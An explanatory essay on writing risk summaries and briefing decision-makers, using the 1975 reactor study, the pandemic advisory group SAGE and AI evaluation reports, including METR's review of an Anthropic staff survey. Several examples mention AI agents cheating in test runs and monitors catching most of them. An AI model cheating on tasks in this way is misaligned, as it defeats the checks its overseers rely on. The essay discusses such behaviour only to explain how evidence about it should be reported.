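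An author can also describe a risk by comparing it with a reference risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If a developer estimated the yearly chance of an equally deadly AI incident at 1 in 1,000, the author could write that this is five times the limit for a factory. Ministers already use such limits to make decisions. But the comparison needs an estimate, and whoever picks the reference can make a risk look large or trivial. Comparing a model with its predecessor needs no absolute figure, but "higher than for previous models" is little use to someone who doesn't know how dangerous those models were.

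When specialists' answers differ so much that a range would run from negligible to alarming, the author can explicitly decline to give an estimate. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission in August, in a passage on automated research, that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". This is more useful to a minister than a confident "low", because she learns that the experts could not agree. She still has to decide, so the author should add what the specialists do agree on and what evidence would narrow the disagreement. For the directors with the 2% limit, the author could write: "We can't tell whether the chance of failure is above or below your limit. Four more weeks of testing by outsiders might settle it."

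## Writing the summary and linking it to the evidence

Many directors and ministers will read only the summary of a report. In one well-documented case from the nuclear industry, a regulator published a three-year risk study and then had to disown the summary, which was the part most people had read.

### The reactor study of 1975

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an estimate of how often American nuclear power plants would have serious accidents and how many people would die. About 60 people worked on it under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The NRC's predecessor had commissioned it to help it advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. The full report was nearly a foot thick, with a 12-page executive summary.

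The summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, compared reactor accidents with fires, explosions, plane crashes, dam failures, hurricanes, earthquakes and meteorites. It estimated the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people, with 100 reactors running, at 1 in a million, about the same as for a meteorite. Other disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

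The graphs behind these comparisons counted only people who died soon after an accident. The team explained in a footnote that they had no figures for delayed deaths from the other disasters, which was a fair reason. Nine pages later, a table covered the cancers that would appear over the following decades. An accident with a 1 in a million yearly chance at each reactor would cause about 170 extra cancers a year among 10 million people, or 3,400 if that rate lasted 20 years. By the study's own estimates, an accident of roughly that likelihood would kill fewer than ten people straight away, so the graphs left out nearly all the victims.

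Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the summary did not adequately show the full consequences of an accident or sufficiently emphasise how uncertain the probabilities were. They found its tone "soothing" and thought the team had written it for the public, not for decision-makers. Commenters on the draft had often asked the team to label the graphs "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but the team never responded.

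The NRC's press release was even less careful. In it, the NRC told reporters that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely "to produce fatal accidents" than other human activities, whereas the summary's figure applied to accidents that killed large numbers of people. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, later sent Congress a policy statement that quoted the press release.

A more faithful summary would still have understated the uncertainty, because the full study did too. Notes under the graphs gave the probabilities a margin of error of a factor of 5. Lewis and colleagues were certain that the real margin was wider, but they could not tell how much wider, or whether the estimates were too high or too low. If the factor of 5 had been right, other disasters would still have been about 2,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people at once. A politician who cared only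 about sudden disasters might therefore have made the same decision with a better summary, but members of Congress considering compensation needed to know about the cancers.

On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. It stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable and told its staff to distribute the summary only with the Lewis review attached. It kept the study's methods, which the reviewers had praised, and supported using them more widely.

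This distinction was hard to get across. Within days, viewers of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* heard that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report. In a reply to a January 23 letter that the NRC (2024) has since released, the commission had to explain that it had not withdrawn support for the study itself.

The summary probably did less damage to formal decisions than this history suggests. In March 1979, a commission lawyer named Lewis (not the physicist) sent a licensing appeal board the results of a staff survey (Lewis, 1979). The staff had found few licensing decisions in which the study played a substantive part, and only three matters that needed another look. But they also found that most of the commission's letters about the study had not properly qualified its uncertainties.

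The most useful finding left out of the summary may have been the one about causes. The full study had identified small coolant leaks, disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. In the summary, the team explained how leaks and disturbances could melt a reactor's core, but did not tell readers that small leaks and human error deserved special attention. On March 28, ten weeks after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A better summary might not have prevented the accident, but a ranking of causes would have given regulators more to act on than a comparison to meteorites did.

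### A card or a full report

Short summaries can also help people use evidence. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a card that describes an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and accuracy in plain words, with a scannable code linking to the full report. The researchers tested the card on 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public.

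Each participant read a card about one supermarket system and a full report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read licence plates in the car park. After reading each document, the participant wrote an email supporting or opposing the system, and the researchers scored the email from 1 to 5.

| | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
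|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public with the card wrote better emails than compliance experts with the report, in little more than half the time.

These effects are large, but the systems were hypothetical and the recommendations had no real consequences. Two of the paper's authors scored the emails without knowing which version each participant had read. High scores went to emails that were specific, made a clear recommendation and used varied arguments about matters such as risks and safeguards. A participant could therefore earn a 5 for a well-argued email in favour of a dangerous system. The card also has sections on most of what the scorers looked for, so participants may have scored well partly by going through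 it section by section.

A board needs to know whether a card leads to better decisions. Researchers could test this by planting a serious flaw in the evidence for some systems and counting how many readers of each version rejected those systems. Some participants already had doubts about the card, including a developer who found it "a little simple" and suspected that something might be missing. That suspicion would probably help a director, since easy texts may make readers overconfident. Only 58% of developers and compliance experts preferred the card, compared with 70% of the public, so a board's specialists may well want both versions.

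### Linking each sentence to its evidence

The code on the card is a simple form of layered reporting, in which a reader can go from a short version to a longer one. In a stricter form, each sentence of the summary points to the passage that supports it, and that passage points to the data. For a test of a filter against dangerous biology questions, the layers might look like this:

1. **Summary.** "Ten outside testers tried for two weeks to get past the filter and failed (section 4.2)."
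2. **Section 4.2.** The testers wrote only in English. "Failed" means that nobody obtained all five steps of a laboratory procedure, although two testers obtained three.
3. **Test record.** Every attempt, the model's answer and the grade.

The author has to look up section 4.2 to cite it, and she may then realise that "failed" is too strong. Few directors will look it up, but one who has doubts will know where to start reading.

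Lewis and colleagues struggled to check the reactor study without such links. When they tried to follow particular subjects through it, they went from the main report to one appendix after another, often without reaching an answer. At least one of the claims they did manage to check was wrong. Rasmussen's team had assured critics that radioactive strontium seeping into a fairly small river would stay well below the permitted level. The reviewers redid the calculation with the study's own figures and found that the strontium would exceed the permitted level for drinking water by a factor of 10.

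Links can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In one appendix, the team referred readers to both the main report and another appendix for a discussion of how a single event could disable several safety systems. Those two documents had about thirty identical pages, so anyone who treated them as separate sources was counting the same argument twice.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that links benchmark scores to their evidence. One example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. A reader who follows the links learns that the score comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that it covers an advanced section of a version called MATH-500, and that it is the share of correct answers. "GPT-5 gets 99% of mathematics problems right" would be a poor summary, because the score covers only that section.

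EvalEval Coalition's site covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, and has one view for researchers and another for policy readers. *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the coalition's guide to the policy view, turns the site's technical checks into four questions: whether an independent party could verify the score, whether anyone tested for the relevant risks, who ran the test, and whether a reader can fairly compare two models. In one of the guide's examples, independent evaluators had produced 69% of the results for a leading model, but in some categories every result came from the developer. An official who saw only the 69% figure might assume that independent evaluators had tested the category she cared about.

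Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail that another evaluator would need to repeat the test, such as a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. This is less serious than it sounds, because a single missing detail makes a result count as incomplete, even if it makes little difference to the score. A board should probably worry more about two of their other findings. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Evaluators may have used different settings, or may tend to repeat tests they find doubtful, so scores reported by only one party are not necessarily as unreliable, but a director can't tell from a single score whether it is.

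Even specialists in reporting can write a summary that doesn't match its source. Reuel and colleagues mention 10 interviews and 101,843 results in their abstract, and 12 interviews and 101,955 results in their introduction. No decision depends on the difference, but checking each number against its source would have caught it.

### What the reader should find at the other end

A link is useful only if it leads to enough detail to judge the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Most of the standard concerns the test itself, including the number of questions, how evaluators graded the answers, which model version they tested and whether its safeguards were on.

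Such details can change what a score means. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI once replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published test of laboratory knowledge with open-ended ones to make the test harder. A reader who didn't know this might compare the new score with older ones and conclude that the model was weaker than it was.

The last part of the standard is the most useful to someone writing a summary. Developers should connect their overall conclusion to the evidence, and explain what result would have proved it wrong and whether they wrote that down in advance. They should also report any notable disagreements and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. A director could ask for these points without reading the rest. For example, Anthropic named no test score that would have changed its view that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. A developer filling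 in this part of the checklist would have to notice that omission.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could follow it perfectly and still describe a poor test, though readers would have a better chance of noticing the test's flaws.

Canada's industry department (ISED) published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as the post on reporting in a series about good practice by several governments' AI institutes, which belong to an international network. The post is consistent with the network's guidance, but it is one member's contribution and not a joint standard. ISED wants evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest, and to give an uncertainty interval with almost every score.

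ISED also recommends giving different readers different levels of detail. The public should get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive details, and developers may need a full account of the weaknesses so they can fix them. If a test of how to get past a model's safeguards were published in full, readers could use it as instructions.

Linking is harder when a sentence in a public summary points to a page that the public can't see. The author can still state what kind of evidence is on that page and who has read it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the withheld details to an independent third party and printing that party's statement in the report. A minister who is allowed to see the page should get a version of the summary with a working link.

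### Who controls the wording

Governments may want a say in the wording of summaries written for them. At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, scientists draft the summaries for policymakers, and delegates from member governments then approve the text line by line. The scientists make sure that each line still agrees with the full report, and references in brackets show which sections support it.

A government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has approved, but delegates can also block sentences they dislike. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead a chapter on international cooperation for the IPCC's 2014 report, complained that delegates agreed to the summary's section on this subject only after almost three-quarters of it had been cut. The full chapter stayed in the report, but far fewer politicians will have read it than the summary.

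The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, also has a summary for policymakers. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the experts who write the report decide what goes in. No delegate can strike out an awkward finding, so no government has committed itself to the wording either. The experts can also work faster. They published editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and two short updates in between, whereas a full round of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. Most of that time goes on research and drafting, but even a few extra months of negotiation would matter in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

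An AI developer could let evaluators veto any summary sentence about their own tests, as scientists can in the IPCC procedure. METR had the final say over its text in the body of Anthropic's system card, but the company's executive summary left out METR's finding of an above-trend result. A veto over sentences wouldn't force a company to include such a finding, though it would stop the company from overstating one. Copying the governments' role in the IPCC procedure would be a mistake if it meant that executives who wanted to release a model approved every line about its risks.

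### Summaries written by language models

An author who has to summarize a 200-page report may be tempted to have a language model do it. Some of her readers will use one to summarize the full report themselves, whatever summary she writes.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader because a model dropped the group a result applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice. For example, "The treatment was effective in this study" would become "the treatment is effective". Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in between 26% and 73% of cases. Asking the models for accuracy made overgeneralisation worse, and newer models tended to do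 worse than older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and described the models' as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations. This figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is easy to misread. If 20 of 100 human summaries overgeneralise, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which corresponds to 55 of 100 summaries, less than three times as many. The difference is still large, but a director who read "five times" would imagine a larger one.

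In an AI report, the same habit would turn "the model refused all 300 requests" into "the model refuses dangerous requests", which presents a test result as a promise about how the model will respond to every future customer.

All ten models are out of date, so these rates don't measure how often the models of late 2026 overgeneralise. Current models are much more capable, but in the study the newer, more capable models tended to do worse than the older ones. An author can test the model she plans to use, for example by giving it 50 passages that each contain an important limit and counting how many summaries lose it. If 3 do, the rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. In a summary with 100 sentences that each condense a passage like these, she should expect about 6 to be too broad, and perhaps as many as 16.

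Some newer tools include a fact-checking step, such as the system that uses a language model to combine published sources into the benchmark descriptions on the Evaluation Cards website. This step should catch a wrong number more easily than a missing limitation, since a sentence can agree with its source and still leave out who took part.

A language model may be more useful as a critic of the summary than as its author. The writer can draft the summary herself and ask the model to find passages in the full report that weaken each sentence. A bad objection takes her only a few minutes to check against the report, but an overgeneralised sentence written by the model may reach a minister if she doesn't notice it.

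### Checking the summary sentence by sentence

Someone should compare each sentence of the summary with the passage it points to, whoever wrote the summary. In the earlier example, 6 of 20 biology students with the model produced a workable laboratory plan, compared with 4 of 20 without it. The draft summary might read, "The model gives novices no meaningful help with biological work." The checker can ask three questions about this sentence.

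1. **Is the scope the same?** Biology students have become "novices", and planning a month of laboratory work has become "biological work". Someone with no training might get more help than the students did, or might be unable to follow the model's advice at all.
2. **Is the claim as strong as the evidence?** The students with the model did better by 10 percentage points, but with such small groups the interval runs from about 17 points worse to 35 points better. The test can't rule out substantial help, so "no meaningful help" is too strong.
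3. **Is a caveat missing that could change the decision?** Nobody tested trained biologists. If the reader is deciding whether to restrict the model, she needs to know that. She probably doesn't need to know which software the students used.

The corrected version might read, "We can't tell from this test whether the model helps biology students plan laboratory work. Six of the 20 students with the model succeeded, compared with four of the 20 without it. Nobody tested trained biologists (section 3.4)."

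The checker should also look for exaggerated danger. "The model raised students' success rate by half" is arithmetically correct, since 6 is 50% more than 4, but a difference of two students is weak evidence of a real effect.

Checking a four-page summary this way is practical. With about 100 sentences, at five minutes each, it would take a little over eight hours. Preferably, someone other than the author should do it, because the author knows what she meant and will tend to read that meaning into the words.

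This kind of check can't detect omissions. Every line of the reactor summary could have passed, and readers would still not have learned how much small leaks and human error mattered. So the checker also needs to start from the full report. Before reading the summary, she can list the ten findings that would most affect the reader's decision, then see how many the summary includes.

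## Briefing decision-makers and checking that they have understood

A minister can misread even a carefully checked summary, and nobody will notice unless she talks to someone about it. On a cross-functional team, an accountant who misread an engineer's summary would say something slightly wrong at the next meeting, and the engineer would correct him. A briefing gives an oversight body some of that exchange, because people who know the evidence present it in person and take questions.

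Briefings also lack some advantages of a written report. People forget or dispute what was said. Hallett's report on political decision-making for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), found that Public Health Wales has no comprehensive record of the advice it gave early in the pandemic. Board members who miss a briefing know less than those who attended. The briefer also decides what to show and how to answer questions, which is a particular worry when she works for the company whose model the board is judging.

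Sending every member a note of the questions and answers would solve most of the problems with records and absences, but dependence on the briefer is harder to fix.

### Scenarios and forecasts in the pandemic

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the British government on Covid-19 and met 105 times. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, chaired the group and regularly briefed Boris Johnson, the prime minister, in person.

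In his evening notes for May 2020, Vallance wrote that Johnson was still confused about the types of Covid test, and could remember the difference for one session but then forgot it. In June he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Vallance did not think Johnson was necessarily unusual. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, told the inquiry that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

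Ministers also confused forecasts with scenarios. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, such as the number of cases next week, while a scenario is an estimate of what would happen under stated conditions. In autumn 2020 the modellers drafted "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which assumed that the government took no countermeasures. The government used them in public to help justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions, although the scenarios had assumed no lockdown.

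An AI minister could easily make the same mistake. Suppose evaluators tell her that agents would cheat in 41,000 of a million daily runs if nobody monitored them. She announces the figure, companies start monitoring, and the monitors stop nine in ten of the cheating runs. Only 4,100 get through, so the evaluators appear to have exaggerated tenfold. Briefers should therefore repeat that the number assumes no monitoring whenever they give it, and add a forecast if they have one.

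To prevent misunderstandings, the Covid modellers wrote explanatory documents, and two of them joined the government's Covid taskforce part-time. From January 2021 Angela McLean, one of their chairs, often attended its meetings to answer questions. Hallett found that the misunderstandings still persisted. She wants governments to prepare a training module on basic scientific and modelling concepts, for ministers and officials to take at the start of an emergency. That might help, though busy ministers could forget what they learn, as they can with briefings.

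Experts need to ask decision-makers questions too. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said they were slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it wasn't clear to him that anything so radical was politically acceptable. A short conversation with a minister might have settled that. But all contact between SAGE and ministers went through Vallance and Whitty. This protected the scientists from political pressure but left them guessing what the government wanted to know.

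### What a single agreed view left out

SAGE's minutes gave ministers one central view of the science and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in the modelling group, thought this gave policymakers too few options and steered them towards a particular one. Whitty and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed in person, but that helped only the people who were there or saw a note of the meeting.

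Jonathan Van-Tam, then one of Whitty's deputies, had a good argument for the single view. If the advisers had given Johnson a range of opinions, he would have asked which one to listen to and ended up relying on one person's judgement instead of a conclusion that many scientists had tested.

Hallett concluded that the agreed view worked well on balance, and one of the modelling group's chairs estimated that it delayed advice by two days at most. But Hallett recommended that minutes also state how confident the group is, explain the main uncertainties and list a range of options. SAGE had rated its confidence only occasionally, and Whitty told her it should have done so more thoroughly from the start.

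An AI company could follow this advice in a few lines. In an earlier example, six of nine specialists put a risk below 1 in 1,000 and one put it at 1 in 50. "The specialists consider the risk very small" would summarize the central view fairly but leave out the disagreement. A better minute would read: "Most of us put the risk below 1 in 1,000, with low confidence. One of us puts it at 1 in 50, because she expects attackers to combine several models. The board could release now, release to fewer customers, or pay for a test of her concern."

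Hallett also recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups during emergencies, unless they have a good reason not to. SAGE's minutes first appeared on May 29, 2020, four months after its first meeting. In its response, the UK Government (2026) agreed that openness is important but wanted to decide case by case, since publishing advice could sometimes cause harm. That reservation is reasonable for an AI report that describes how to get past a safeguard. Even then, every minister with a say in the decision could receive the same note.

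### Directors who don't ask

Company boards have dealt with a similar problem for years, because they oversee cybersecurity and few directors know much about it. *Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) analyses interviews from 2021 with 18 senior people at large British organisations, including executives, outside directors, security chiefs and consultants. The interviewees agreed that a director's main job was to ask the right questions. Several said that directors often didn't ask them, for fear of looking ignorant.

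The directors instead tended to ask about money. One security chief said his board always asked whether it was giving him enough. Another had to explain that he needed less money and more scrutiny. Most interviewees said that approving a budget was the only real decision boards made about cybersecurity.

As a result, the security chiefs had most of the power. They, or the executives above them, chose what the board heard, and some security chiefs also trained the directors to question them. One did this because he wanted tougher questions, but a less scrupulous chief could teach a board to ask only questions that he could comfortably answer. Opdenbusch and colleagues recommend that security chiefs not be the only people who train directors.

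Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the researchers found their first participants through contacts of Britain's cybersecurity agency, who may take the subject more seriously than most. Surveys don't settle the question either. IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders but are they being heard* (2026) reported that 95% of 653 security chiefs regularly update their boards, but the accompanying study of directors covered only 17 people. In a 2025 survey by NACD, the American directors' association, listed in its *Governance Surveys*, about three-quarters of 160 respondents thought their board understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it effectively. They were rating their own boards, and directors who had misunderstood a briefing might not know it.

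If a chair ends an AI briefing by asking "Any questions?" and nobody speaks, the chair learns little about whether people understood. Doctors have the same difficulty with patients. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of medical research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, and most did so by asking whether there were any questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that nearly 83% included no confirmation of understanding.

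### Teach-back

Some doctors and nurses use a better check, called teach-back. They explain something, then ask the patient to repeat it in his or her own words. If the patient gets it wrong, they explain and check again.

*Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, and 19 found some benefit. In one, emergency patients recalled 82.1% of their discharge instructions with teach-back and 70.0% without it. In another, 86% of 42 patients with lung disease used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and all of them did after a second. That study had no comparison group, but it shows why the second check matters.

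The evidence is weaker than 19 out of 20 makes it sound. Talevski and colleagues rated only four of the studies as strong and rated seven as weak. In one of the weak studies, patients with diabetes who had teach-back remembered more than other patients immediately afterwards, but not two weeks later. Johnson's trouble with the types of Covid test followed the same pattern. A board that hears a briefing in March and votes in April should probably repeat the check before the vote.

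A more recent analysis of adult patients, cited in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, found that teach-back had no consistent effect on knowledge, although patients became more confident that they could manage their own care. These findings were of low to very low certainty. If they are right, directors could leave a teach-back session more confident without knowing more, so someone has to listen critically to what they say.

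Briefing a board is more like a handover between clinicians than a conversation with a patient. In I-PASS, a routine for handing patients over between shifts, the clinician taking over summarises what she has heard. According to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% when trainee doctors first adopted it. But the programme had several other parts, so these figures don't show how much the summary contributed.

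People also overestimate how often they check that others have understood. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a study in which trainee doctors believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. A board that wants this check should put it on the agenda.

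### Three questions for a board

None of these studies involved a board, but the method is easy to adapt for one. In an earlier example, directors would let an AI agent work alone if it cheated in fewer than 60 of every 1,000 runs. It cheated in 41, but the true figure could be anywhere from 15 to 110. After the briefing, the chair could ask three directors one question each.

1. **What was found?** A director might say, "It cheats 41 times in 1,000, so it's within our limit." The evaluator would then explain again that the true rate could be well over 60. This mistake is likely, since even officials who work with evidence paid little attention to such ranges in experiments.
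2. **What would change the conclusion?** A good answer would be, "Tests in more situations might show that the rate is below 60, and then we could let it work alone." A director who says "more runs" has missed that repeating the same 25 situations would hardly narrow the range.
3. **What happens if we do nothing?** Here the agent keeps working under supervision, at a cost of perhaps $30,000 a week. In another case, doing nothing might mean that a release goes ahead because the executives have already approved it.

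People often overlook the last question. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of patients in Romania, found that they commonly misunderstood the consequences of refusing a procedure. The British Treasury overlooked the question in September 2020, when the government was considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. Hallett describes a briefing paper for the chancellor that called the lockdown's economic effect "catastrophic" but did not analyse the economic effect of not having one.

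Asking all seven directors all three questions, at a minute per answer, would take 21 minutes. That is a lot for a board, since one director whom Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed put the time for overseeing an entire company at 16 hours a year. Asking three directors one question each takes a few minutes, and the others can speak up if they would have answered differently.

Directors may feel they are taking an exam when someone checks their understanding, which could make the frightened ones even quieter. The evaluator can present the check as a test of her own work by saying, "I'd like to check that I explained this properly." Alternatively, a director can dictate the reason for the decision into the minutes while the evaluator listens for mistakes. This also leaves a record of what the board believed when it decided.

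Teach-back can't reveal that a briefing was misleading. If the evaluator leaves out a serious weakness, a director can answer all three questions correctly and still not know about it.

### The reader's own interpreter

An oversight body can depend less on the briefer if someone on its own side understands the evidence. For a board, the obvious choice is a technical director, who has a vote, owes duties to the company and can question executives at every meeting. In the cyber interviews, one director who knew the subject said his questions had led executives to start sending more technical people to meetings.

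Such directors are rare. *State of Cyber Awareness in the Boardroom* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reported that 12% of S&P 500 companies had a current or former cyber expert on the board. Experts' knowledge also goes out of date, and in AI that could happen within a year of leaving a technical job. The hidden-profile experiments also suggest that a point only one director knows may never come up.

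A board could instead hire an outside adviser, who can spend days on a system card and keep working in the field. But her other business could bias her advice. Some of the cyber interviewees distrusted security auditors because the auditors' firms also wanted consulting contracts. An AI board could pay its adviser from its own budget and forbid her to sell anything to the executives, though the best candidates may have worked for a developer or hope to.

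Government science advisers can draw on many other scientists, but ministers may not meet them. More than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, set up a separate advisory group partly because she couldn't question SAGE's members directly. Her interim chief medical officer, Gregor Smith, attended only 8 of the new group's 40 meetings in 2020, so he heard much of the discussion second-hand.

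A public body such as Britain's AISI can test models itself, which none of the others can easily do. A minister who doubts a developer's figure can ask AISI what its own tests found. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still needs developers' goodwill to see a model before release.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also serves more than one audience, describing itself as an "independent technical partner to labs" as well as a source of evidence for governments. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it explained that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Close cooperation probably gets it better information than a hostile regulator would receive, but could also make staff reluctant to give a minister a blunt assessment that might lose them access to the next model.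 In August, AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had affected real people during a test, which suggests that it will publish awkward findings, at least about an incident that was partly its own responsibility.

The best arrangement for a company board is probably a technical director with a small budget for outside advice. A minister needs a science adviser who knows what the minister is deciding, and a testing body that can test models without the developers' permission. In Britain, giving a body that power would require a new law.

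### When the interpreter makes the decision

If only one person can interpret the evidence for the others, that person can end up deciding what happens. Opdenbusch and colleagues found that on boards with a director who knew cybersecurity, power moved from the security chief to that director. The other directors were no better able to judge than before.

The problem was more serious in Northern Ireland. Its chief medical officer, Michael McBride, and the health department's chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, had a great deal of control over the scientific advice that reached ministers. McBride was also part of the department's management. Young was on sick leave from February 12 to March 23, 2020, and Northern Ireland had no scientific advisory group of its own until he set one up on April 27. Ministers never received the group's minutes. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy first minister, told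 the inquiry that she still didn't know whether the advisers had interpreted SAGE's work themselves or repeated the views of their counterparts elsewhere in the UK.

Hallett found no evidence that politicians in Northern Ireland had asked for the papers, so the advisers were not solely to blame. She recommended that the chief medical officer become independent of the health department.

Politicians may prefer to let the interpreter decide. Between March 17 and April 17, 2020, British ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for decisions that also involved economic and social judgements, and may have contributed to the abuse scientists received. "We followed AISI's advice" would have the same effect if a minister used it to explain why she allowed or opposed a model's release.

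A second interpreter makes it harder for one person to control the evidence. In September 2020 Johnson met scientists who disagreed with the mainstream view in SAGE. Such a meeting can expose a weak argument, but it also lets a leader pick the expert who agrees with him. The decision-maker should hear both interpreters on the same question and ask each what evidence would change the other's mind.

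The board can also record its interpreter's advice separately from its own reasons. For the agent that might exceed the limit of 60, the minute could read: "Our adviser recommended letting the agent work alone. We will keep supervising it because the true rate could be above our limit and we have the resources to supervise it for another month." Directors who agree with their adviser should also be able to state their own reasons. If they can record only her recommendation, they should ask her to explain the evidence again before they vote.

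## Having outsiders check the summary against the evidence

A board's adviser can explain what a summary means but usually can't check it against evidence that only the company holds. An outside reviewer can do this if the company lets her read both. METR has twice done so for the part of Anthropic's risk reports that covers automated research, the danger that models will do so much research that progress in AI or another field speeds up out of control. Both times METR agreed that the risk was small, but it also found problems that nobody could have found from the published report alone.

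### A survey of 16 people

In February 2026 Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Most of the company's tests of research ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the survey in detail.

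The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% therefore had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1 in 1,000. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

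The survey's framing may also have encouraged low answers, though METR considered this a minor issue. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and told staff at the start that their answers would be a main input to deciding whether that level applied. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic asked only the people with the more worrying answers to think again, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question.

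Anthropic then reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR proposed a more accurate version, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer. Going from 16 to 15 hardly changes the evidence. The four changed answers and the width of the lowest box matter more.

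METR also doubted that staff can judge how much AI affects their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff also overestimated how much AI helped them, the survey exaggerated the risk.

The most serious gap was in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that models could speed up progress enormously without doing everything, for example if they wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

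METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the February report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research.

"METR agreed that the risk was very low" is therefore true, and it is enough for a director deciding whether to keep Opus 4.6 on sale. But it would badly mislead a director who wants to know whether the company's methods will catch the next dangerous model, because it leaves out that the evidence in the report would not have convinced METR.

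Readers could also be misled by reading the wrong version of the review. METR wrote one version about the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. In the second, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, because it expected the company to add the missing answer. METR recommends reading the first.

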